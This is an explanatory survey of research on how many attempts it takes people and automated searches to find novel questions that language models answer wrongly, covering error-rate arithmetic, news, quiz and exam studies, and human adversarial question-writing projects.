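# How much adversarial effort it takes to make language models fail on novel questions

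## What is a failure on a novel question, and how is the effort to find one measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They answer most new questions correctly, yet people keep finding simple ones that they get wrong. For example, which compass direction does not appear in the name of any US state? The answer is east, since North Dakota, South Dakota and West Virginia cover the other three. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, by Sung, Gor and colleagues, shows three human answers to this question, all "East", and three answers from language models, "South", "West" and "East". The models in the paper date from 2020 to 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

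Some researchers measure how often models make errors on ordinary questions. Others search for errors, by hand or with software. How much effort the search takes depends heavily on what counts as an error, a novel question and effort.

### Failures and novel questions

A failure is a wrong answer to a clear question that has a checkable right answer. This definition excludes requests for an essay or for career advice, because two sensible people could grade the result differently. It also excludes attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Declined questions need a separate count, because a model that errs on 5% of questions and declines 30% is much safer to rely on than one that errs on 35%. For false-premise questions, which assume something untrue, a good answer points out the error. A model asked what year Canada joined the European Union should say that Canada never joined, and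 naming any year is a failure.

A novel question is one whose text and answer are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, though its topic or form may have been. Novelty matters because a question, like a riddle, doesn't test anyone who has already heard the answer. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, contrast this requirement with the older machine learning practice of drawing training and test examples at random from the same source. For language models, they want tests in which no item is too similar to anything the model has seen before. They leave open how to measure similarity, and they concede that novelty is hard to assure because training sets are enormous and their contents are often unclear, which is why the definition says "unlikely". As a rule of thumb, they count a question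 as leaked as soon as somebody posts it online or sends it over a network to a model.

Novelty comes in degrees, and the smallest is a new wording of an old problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as the capacity to reproduce earlier text almost exactly. This capacity typically survives only small changes of wording, so even a paraphrase provides some test of whether a model is relying on it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to the original wording of each multiple-choice question and five paraphrases. Only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer for all six wordings.

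A larger step is a new problem of a known type, such as a school arithmetic exercise with a new combination of names and numbers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 100,000 such variants from each of nine exercise templates.

A model cannot work out new facts by reasoning. *MatheMagic* (2025) cites AntiLeakBench, a test of facts that changed after the model's training ended. A model without web access can only guess or decline to answer, and a wrong guess reveals little about how well it reasons. New types of task are furthest from the training data. *MatheMagic* itself changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by requiring the final result in another number base, on the view that adapting to new rules shows more than solving ever harder problems under the old ones. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) has a comparable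 scale for whole systems, running from "local" generalization (new cases of a known task) through "broad" (unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks) to "extreme" (an unknown range of tasks and domains).

An altered familiar question is a well-known puzzle with a slight change that makes the well-known answer wrong. Such questions are hard to place on any such scale because the answer is new but almost all of the text is old.

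### Searching for failures, and checking them

The base error rate is the share of wrong answers on questions chosen without regard to what the model gets wrong. In adversarial search, by contrast, someone writes, edits or filters questions to find ones the model gets wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) used both writing and filtering. Students on a graduate course each proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading models of about October 2025 had failed. The organisers then removed questions that models solved easily or people found too hard. A model's error rate on such a collection is therefore not its base error rate. Keeping questions because a particular solver got them wrong also creates a selection effect, which distorts later comparisons with that solver.

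Many searches put a model in the loop, meaning the question writer sees the model's answer at once and can try again. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this arrangement for a task in which the model judges whether a sentence follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A paid writer received a passage and one of the three labels, wrote a sentence to match, and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model judged correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten in later rounds.

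Writers make mistakes, though, so an apparent failure may be due to a faulty question. Sung and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Georgia, to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are right answers. A verified failure is a model error that other people have confirmed. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, two more people checked each apparent failure, a third broke ties, and the team threw out examples on which the checkers and the writer still disagreed. The models disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, but confirmed errors made up only 9.52%. That is one apparent failure in every 5.4 examples and one verified failure in every 10.5, so without the checking, these models would have looked almost twice as easy to defeat.

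A sound question may still be hard for people, so a test also needs a human baseline, which is the measured accuracy of people on the same questions under stated conditions. Sung and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, calling a question adversarial if skilled people consistently answer it correctly and models do not. Their measure starts from the gap $\mu$ between the probability that a skilled person answers correctly and the probability that a skilled model does, and divides it by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the disagreement among the most skilled people. Disagreement among these people therefore lowers a question's score, however badly models do on it.

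### Units of effort

The most common unit of effort is the attempt, which is one question tried on the model. Attempts per failure is the average number of questions tried for each verified failure found. Attempts are easy to count, but the count leaves out thinking time. A writer who thinks for an hour before trying a question has made one attempt, and so has a writer who types the first thing that comes to mind. Minutes of human work include this thinking time, and Nie and colleagues recorded both attempts and minutes. Money puts wages, bonuses and computing charges on one scale, but the total depends on local wages and the provider's prices that year.

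Automated searches usually count queries (calls to the model). *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) limits its search by either the number of calls or the total price of the text processed, and compares methods by cost per error. In one comparison, the budget was 20,000 calls to the model under test, plus the cost of generating the questions.

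One attempt can take many queries. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question many times, in some settings 24 times, and took the majority answer, so a single attempt could take 24 queries. Any total for effort should also include writing the questions and checking the results, which can be more work than asking the questions.

### The arithmetic of attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt produces a verified failure, and assume for now that $p$ is constant and attempts are independent. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is then $1/p$. The chance that none of $n$ attempts produces a failure is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

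With $p = 0.2$ the expected number is 5 attempts. With $p = 0.01$ it is 100. The chance of having found something grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure, $p = 0.2$ | Chance of at least one failure, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of attempts needed has a long tail that averages do not show. At $p = 0.01$, half of all searchers find a failure within 69 attempts, but more than a third still have not found one after 100.

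If a search finds no failure, the failure rate $p$ could be zero or just small. The largest value of $p$ that remains plausible after $n$ attempts satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After $n$ attempts without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. The rule comes from medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which concerns tests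 for harmful output but uses the same formula, gives the exact number as 299.

The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Three hundred unsuccessful attempts by beginners are weak evidence about what an expert might find. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues more generally that a count can be interpreted only alongside the rule for choosing trials, the behaviour sought and the criterion for an error. A reported "0%" without the number of trials doesn't establish that the count was zero, because the figure may be rounded.

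The weakest assumption here is that $p$ is constant. A writer who sees the model's answer after each attempt learns from it, which should raise $p$, but may also run out of good ideas, which lowers it. $p$ also varies between writers. Suppose half of a group succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 5%. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the group needs about 3.6 attempts per failure, but if everyone continues until their first success, writers need 11 attempts on average. Both figures are correct, so a study has to state when its writers stopped.

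### Why one run is not enough

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Average scores over many questions vary much less between runs than results on single items do. In *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, almost 90% of results varied by less than one point across three runs of each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of programming assistants, the overall scores from five runs of one mid-range model had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the model passed only 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

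"The model failed this question" can mean that it fails nine times in ten or once in ten, and a single wrong answer is not enough to tell which. Asking repeatedly also makes a failure more likely to turn up. If a model errs on a question in 10% of runs, someone who asks it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. The count of attempts should include all 20 tries, even though a screenshot of the wrong answer shows only one.

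Tang (2026) tests models on *BrainBench*, a set of 100 short commonsense questions, and reports two measures. Accuracy is the share of all runs with a right answer, and consistency is the share of questions that the model gets right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason at length before answering, scored 80.3% on accuracy and 74.0% on consistency, while the much weaker GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7% and 24.0%. Consistency cannot rise as runs are added, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. The paper gives conflicting numbers, stating ten runs per question but also 300 responses for 100 questions, which would be three runs per question.

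Other researchers try to remove chance errors before counting failures. Kim and colleagues use majority votes, and Song and colleagues ask each question in several equivalent wordings. However, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on a project-management exam, found very little variation between runs and warns that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

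### The conditions behind a rate

A failure rate applies to a particular version of a model, with particular thinking settings and tools. On Tang's questions, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, so a rate for "GPT" would be meaningless. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers, added about three points to the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 and of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same test. The change in single categories ranged from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 33, though some of that is surely noise, since each category had only five questions. Web search can turn a question about last week's news from impossible to trivial, and the ability to run code makes errors in long multiplication easier to avoid.

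The text around the question can matter as much as any of these. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), one model was asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. It answered correctly in 0, 6 or 20 of 20 trials, depending on the instructions that came with the question. Kaur likewise concludes that the rate of harmful output a test records depends on the method of asking and the scoring rule as well as on the model.

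### Average and worst case

Under fixed conditions, a model answers question $q$ wrongly with probability $f(q)$. Average performance is the mean of $f(q)$ over a stated population of questions, and the base error rate estimates it. Worst-case performance is the largest $f(q)$ in a stated set. The two can differ greatly because failures cluster. Kim and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, thousands of versions of an exercise about a juggler's coloured balls, and 82% of its failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. On another exercise, they estimated the same model's failure rate at 0.0254%, or about one question in 4,000.

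Testing random questions is a poor way to study errors that rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million questions. A search that moves towards the clusters needs far fewer questions, but its raw failure count doesn't estimate the average failure rate unless one corrects for how the search chose them.

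Someone who asks a model varied, everyday questions mostly wants to know its average error rate. That average is of little use to a person whose work keeps bringing back the one input on which the model fails, or to a company whose customers enjoy tripping the model up. Attempts per failure instead measures how quickly a particular kind of searcher gets from typical questions to ones the model fails on. A model with a lower average error rate can still be easier to defeat if its few errors are on the questions people try first.

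## How often do models fail on new questions that nobody selected to defeat them?

Measuring a base error rate requires questions that nobody chose for being hard for models, and many well-known tests don't qualify. Humanity's Last Exam kept only expert questions that leading models had failed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise kept only factual questions that remained challenging for models. News articles, quizzes and national examinations are better sources because their writers usually have no interest in what models get wrong.

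### Same-day news

This morning's news cannot be in a model's training data. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about the day's news on each of 14 days in February 2026. Every day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then wrote 25 questions a day for each service in the language of its articles, for a total of 2,100.

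Each question was about a specific fact, such as a figure, name or place, and had five options. The wrong options were close to the truth, for example a nearby number or a statement by a different person. Software checked the format of the questions, and the study describes no step that removed questions based on whether models got them right. All six chatbots answered the same questions at about the same time, with web search on.

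| Chatbot | Right answers | Questions per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 16 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 3 |

The top two are too close to rank, especially since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Part of the gap exists because the BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories. The chatbots' searches also tended to turn up English pages on the same subject with different figures.

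Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed most of them to poor search results. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant, and in 32.7% it had relied on a page about the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page.

Some of these answers aren't clear failures. One question was about the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. Grok 4 looked up the figures for all six seasons, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", but the BBC article had "about six million". Another 9.2% of the wrong answers were malformed. In one case, GPT-5 explained that option D was right but submitted A. Without the malformed answers and all those based on a page with different details, the overall error rate would drop from 11.9% to 6.9%. The rate of clear failures is probably in between,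 since many of those pages were the wrong ones to use.

The answer options also helped the chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day in April, with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three models did the grading. The graders counted replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so the 29% to 30% marked wrong includes questions the chatbots declined to answer. People who try to defeat a chatbot usually type open questions, so the result without options is a better comparison for their efforts, even though it overstates the failures. The study has no human baseline, because the researchers could not organise one in time for each day's news.

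With web search switched off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. Their training data had ended more than a year earlier, but some questions about new stories depended on older facts. For example, a question about a murder-for-hire case could be answered by knowing which part of the Indian government houses its foreign intelligence service.

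### News questions with a false detail

For four of the days, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote altered questions based on US and Canada news. Each contained one subtle error about a real event, such as the wrong person, the wrong time or an invented detail. Each also had a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". In one, the chatbot had to give the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly died at 84. GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson", but the right choice was "None of the above" because the man who had died was his father, the civil-rights leader.

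Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots on 100 altered questions each. They left out GPT-4o mini because it was weaker to begin with, and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions. They measured how often each chatbot chose the right option and, separately, how often it pointed out or corrected the false detail in its written reasoning.

| Chatbot | Right on ordinary US and Canada questions (14 days) | Right on altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
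|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored 19.0% on the 100 questions (95% confidence interval about 13% to 28%), barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. Its daily scores ranged from 12% to 28%. With 25 questions a day, chance alone would produce about that much variation, so there is no sign that one unusual day caused the result.

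Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from news stories, and the study mentions no stage at which anyone tested them on GPT-5 beforehand, or rewrote or dropped those it answered correctly. At an error rate of 81%, it takes an average of 1.2 questions to get an apparent failure. The failures are unconfirmed because Suzgun and colleagues do not report having people check the altered questions.

The scoring was also strict. A chatbot that pointed out the mix-up between the two Jacksons and then gave the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, would have lost the point. This may help explain why Claude noticed 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time. If failure means not pointing out the false detail, Claude's failure rate falls from 54% to 22%, and GPT-5's, the highest on both measures, falls from 81% to 64%. Grok 4's rises from 30% to 41%, because its searches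 often led it to the right option without any mention of the error.

Only some everyday questions contain such errors. On the same four days, GPT-5 got 12% of the ordinary questions wrong. If one in ten of a user's news questions contained such an error, GPT-5 would get $0.9 \times 12\% + 0.1 \times 81\% \approx 19\%$ of them wrong, and the questions with errors would account for more than 40% of the wrong answers.

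### Quiz questions written for people

Quizzes cover older, everyday knowledge. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) built TriviaRoomQA from OpenQuizzDB, a free website whose contributors write quizzes for human players. It has 8,640 questions in French on 288 topics. Each question has four options and one of three difficulty levels, and 3,300 are also available in five other European languages. They don't describe filtering the questions by how models answered them.

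The questions are less certain to be novel than news questions, because they were already online. Sculley and colleagues would count them all as leaked. But FineWeb2, a very large collection of web text for training models, contains only 214 mentions of the website, so the models have probably seen few of the quizzes.

Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They did not test the strongest closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The software took whichever of the four options a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models could not reason in writing or decline to answer.

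The models averaged 53%, where guessing gives 25%. Those with fewer than 20 billion parameters scored between 35% and 64%, and the larger ones between 41% and 72%. Topic made a large difference:

| Category | Average accuracy of the 30 models |
|---|---|
| History | 69% |
| Mathematics | 67% |
| Geography | 63% |
| News | 50% |
| Films | 49% |
| Food | 47% |
| Music | 46% |

All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat historical and geographical facts more often than facts about popular culture. On average, a model answered 52% of the 3,300 translated questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, so many failures on these questions depended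 on the language and were not simply due to a missing fact.

All 30 models failed on the same 362 questions, or 4.2% of the French set. If they had been guessing independently, we would expect only one or two such questions, since $0.75^{30}$ is about 0.02%. So either the models tend to choose the same wrong options or some of the official answers are wrong. Mosolova and Seddah did not check every question and relied on the website's review.

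Web search removed many of the errors. Accuracy rose from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, but only from 51% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of similar size. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that the difference depends on how well a model writes search queries.

They also ran a pilot comparison with five French-speaking colleagues on the models' six best and six worst topics. The models beat the people on the best topics, which included city nicknames and Alan Turing, but lost on the worst, which included French cheeses and the French comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. One would expect this result, because they chose the topics by the models' own scores and some of the worst topics favored French speakers.

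On the models' worst topics, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to 25% at every level. Mosolova and Seddah conclude that difficulty works differently for models. But the choice of topics could also produce this pattern, because a model that averages about 25% on a topic can't do much better than that on the beginner questions. A comparison on randomly chosen topics would avoid this problem.

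### New examinations

Examiners write questions to test people, and a model trained before an exam took place cannot have seen its questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English versions of successive Polish exams for doctors and dentists. The questions from spring 2024 onwards came out after most of the models' training cutoffs. If the models had mainly been recalling old exams, their accuracy should have dropped on the newer ones.

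Accuracy did not visibly drop on the newer exam papers. In several cases, accuracy on the 2025 papers was close to the average for 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 results did not stand out either. These models seem to make about as many errors on a new paper about established medical knowledge as on an old one. But differences in difficulty between years could hide a small decline, and results would also be stable if the examining board reused old questions.

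Rewording old questions can apparently lower models' accuracy more than giving them a new exam. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style questions that has been online for years, and replaced direct references with indirect ones. The average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Part of the drop may be because the models had memorized the original questions. However, a question that describes something without naming it may also be harder for people, and MMLU is unusually likely to have been in the training data. The drop therefore cannot simply be added to the error rate on a new exam.

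Examination questions are hard to keep out of models' training data. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test based on two sets of Greek examinations, left one set's 2026 papers out of its published data. Those papers were already available as PDF and Word files, though, so a future model could still learn from them. *Pass or Fail?* considers it very unlikely that models have memorized the answers from such untidy files but does not rule it out.

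### Obscure facts

On obscure facts, a model's error rate depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a database of linked facts, sorts replies into correct, wrong and declined. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were both correct on 38.8% of the questions, but Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined much more often. Declining too often also makes a model less useful, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

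In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) similarly tested expert knowledge for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question was which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models had no web access and were told to answer only if confident. Another model graded each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

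Jackson and colleagues tested these questions on models from many laboratories to make sure that the set was hard enough, and the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. Leading models still answer many of the questions correctly, but their error rates are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered sample of expert facts.

Artificial Analysis publishes three figures that can be used to calculate the percentage of wrong answers. If $R$ is the percentage of correct answers and $W$ the percentage of wrong ones, the figures are $R$, the net score $N = R - W$, and the "hallucination rate" $H = W/(100 - R)$. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong.

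In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score (percent correct minus percent wrong) was 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions, and the other 10% were partly correct or declined. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving $R - W = 54$ and $W = 0.11(100 - R)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the percentages correct and wrong, gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong, less than a quarter of Claude's error rate. Over a third of Gemini's responses were therefore partly correct or declined. At these rates, finding one wrong answer by asking obscure questions would take an average of about 5 attempts with Claude and 22 with Gemini.

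The rates have changed quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the older set of questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 57% correct and 37% wrong. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% correct and 24% wrong on the same set.

Leaked questions do not seem to be inflating the scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. But the facts tested are mostly old. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set had answers that first became available in 2025.

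A model can fail to recall an old fact that it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test but often failed to recall them. The problem was worst for rarely mentioned facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking for a book's author when most texts start from the author. With thinking mode, the models recalled a substantial share of the facts they had missed.

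### The same models on different kinds of question

Comparing error rates between studies is risky, because the models, answer formats and rules on declining all differ. The news study and the original test of obscure facts share two models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and the news study changed one condition at a time. Their shares of wrong answers are as follows:

| Questions | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
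| US and Canada news, with web search | 11% | 3% |
| The same news questions, without web search | about 42% | about 49% |
| US and Canada news with a false detail, with web search | 81% | 30% |
| Obscure expert facts, no web search, declining allowed | 49% | 39% |

A false detail hurt GPT-5 much more than losing web search did, while the reverse was true for Grok 4, so no ranking of the kinds of novelty by difficulty holds for every model. The row on obscure facts is only roughly comparable with the others because those questions had no answer options. The news questions without search had five, which makes a lucky guess much more likely.

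New questions of a known type can be far easier than any of these. On the arithmetic exercise, for example, Kim and colleagues' much smaller model failed about once in 4,000 questions. The results on the Polish medical papers are consistent with this, since new questions about established knowledge caused no visible increase in errors.

These rates are the baseline for judging a deliberate search. If a search needs seven attempts per failure, it does no better against GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about the day's news than asking questions from an automatic writer that never saw GPT-5's answers. At the same rate, it would find failures about three times as fast as asking such questions against Gemini 3 Flash, and more than 500 times as fast on the arithmetic exercise.

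## How many attempts does a person need to write a question a model gets wrong?

The most detailed measurements of human effort come from Adversarial NLI, which predates ChatGPT. Nie and colleagues recruited writers for it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

### Three rounds against an improving model

One passage in the project explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker who needed a sentence that contradicted the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified the sentence as following from the passage. Two people then checked it. One agreed with the worker, and the other thought the passage left the matter open. A third person sided with the worker, so the example counted as a verified model failure.

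The project had three rounds. In round one, workers tried to make BERT-Large fail. BERT-Large is a 2018 model, small by current standards, and it had been trained on two older collections of sentences for the same task. For round two, Nie and colleagues switched to a stronger model, RoBERTa, and added the round-one sentences to its training data. They also trained several copies and picked one at random for each try, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round three, they added the round-two sentences to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. Workers earned more as the rounds got harder, and they received a bonus for each confirmed model error.

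| Round | Apparent failures | Verified failures | Attempts per verified failure | Average tries, as reported | Average time, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Wikipedia) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 (Wikipedia) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 12.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 (all passages) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 11.6 | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |
| 3 (Wikipedia only) | 14.8% | 6.9% | 14.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 minutes |
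| All rounds | 18.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 minutes |

The verified failure rate works out to many more attempts per verified failure than the average number of tries Nie and colleagues report. This is probably because workers stopped as soon as the model disagreed with them, before anyone had checked the sentence. The 3.4 tries reported for round one closely match the rate of apparent failures (1/0.297 is about 3.4). If the reported times also run only to the first apparent failure, a verified failure took about nine minutes on average over the whole project, rather than the reported time of just under five.

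Across all rounds, the medians were 3 tries and 2.6 minutes, both lower than the averages. Most workers succeeded quickly, but a minority of difficult passages took much longer.

On Wikipedia passages, attempts per verified failure rose from 5.5 to 12.4 and then to 14.5 as the model improved. The limit on tries was raised after round one, which may explain part of the first increase, since workers could make more attempts on passages where the model made no easy mistakes. Higher pay may have made the increase smaller by encouraging better attempts.

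Once the model was reasonably good, the sentences these untrained workers wrote to defeat it caused errors about as often as ordinary test sentences did. In round two, the workers' sentences caused errors 8.1% of the time. The same type of model was wrong on about 7% and 9% of the sentences in two older collections, which were written without a model to test against. The gap was larger in round one, at 18.3% for the workers and about 9% and 13% for the older collections. The comparison is rough for two reasons. The model had trained on sentences much like those in the older collections, which made them easier for it. On the other hand, some of its errors there may be due to disputable labels, whereas the workers' figure includes only confirmed errors.

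### Questions about photographs

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar search against a model that answers questions about photographs. Mechanical Turk workers looked at a picture, typed questions and reported when the model's answer was wrong. One worker asked how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. The correct answer was four. Sheng and colleagues later tested three other models on the same question, and they answered one, one and two.

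Workers needed an average of 5.25 tries and 3.8 minutes to find a question the model got wrong. Other workers checked each reported failure, as in Adversarial NLI, and also rejected questions that didn't need the picture, such as one asking for the capital of the USA. Workers reported failures on 43.7% of 75,669 questions, and the checkers confirmed failures on 37.7%.

A rate of 37.7% implies 2.7 questions per verified failure, about half the reported average of 5.25 tries. Sheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may arise because the 75,669 submitted questions leave out some of the unsuccessful tries. The discrepancy matters because they compare their 37.7% with the 9.5% in Adversarial NLI and conclude that models are much easier to defeat on photographs. But the average in Adversarial NLI was 5.7 tries, which suggests that the two tasks are about equally hard. Workers could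 also skip a photograph after three unsuccessful questions, which removed some of the hardest cases.

The base error rate is uncertain here too. The model was wrong on about 26% of an older collection of questions about photographs, but that collection's official answers are disputable, and people matched them only 81% of the time. Its instructions also asked for questions that a "smart robot" probably couldn't answer, so its writers too were trying to defeat a machine, although an imagined one.

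### Twenty rounds with and without updates

The model, the pay and the number of tries allowed all changed from one round of Adversarial NLI to the next. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), using a simpler version of the task in which a sentence either follows from a passage or doesn't.

Wallace and colleagues split the work between three separate groups of workers. The first group wrote sentences without seeing a model. The second wrote against a model that stayed the same throughout. The third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. The groups worked in parallel for 20 rounds, with 550 sentences per round about the same ten passages. Workers in the second and third groups received a bonus for each confirmed failure.

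The rate of verified failures stayed roughly constant over 20 rounds for workers facing the fixed model, but fell for those facing the retrained model. Since both groups started with the same model and had the same passages and rules, this is good evidence that people have to work harder to find each failure as a model improves. The effect may not be the same size for chatbots, because the retrained model was trained on the same passages that the workers kept using, whereas a new chatbot has to improve on questions nobody has written yet.

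The constant rate against the fixed model also suggests that the workers as a group neither got better at making it fail nor ran out of ideas. Individual workers may have done either, since the mix of workers changed from round to round. Wallace and colleagues attribute the fluctuations between rounds to differences in the workers' success rates. They had each worker write ten sentences in a row about one passage because they found that workers who had time to get to know the model wrote harder sentences.

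Checkers also disagreed about slightly more of the sentences written against a model. Because of the checkers' disagreements and complaints, Wallace and colleagues discarded 30% of the sentences written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one.

### Experts against several chatbots

Humanity's Last Exam provides the largest count of expert attempts to write questions that chatbots get wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it to collect difficult academic questions with short, checkable answers. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

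Contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report more than 70,000 logged attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that the models failed. That is a success rate of about 19%, or 5.4 attempts per apparent failure. A later account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organisations and the contributors, gives the numbers that remained after review:

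| Stage | Questions | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by the models | 13,000 | 5.4 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 11.7 |
| Published exam | 2,500 | 28 |

The figure of 28 attempts per published question doesn't measure attempts per failure, because the organisers kept some good questions for a private test set. Reviewers could also reject a question as too simple, too open-ended or too easy to look up, even if the models had truly failed it.

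The 5.4 attempts came from highly qualified people. Nearly 1,000 contributors had questions accepted, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The prizes come to about $38 per question that the models failed, not counting the contributors' time, which was probably worth far more.

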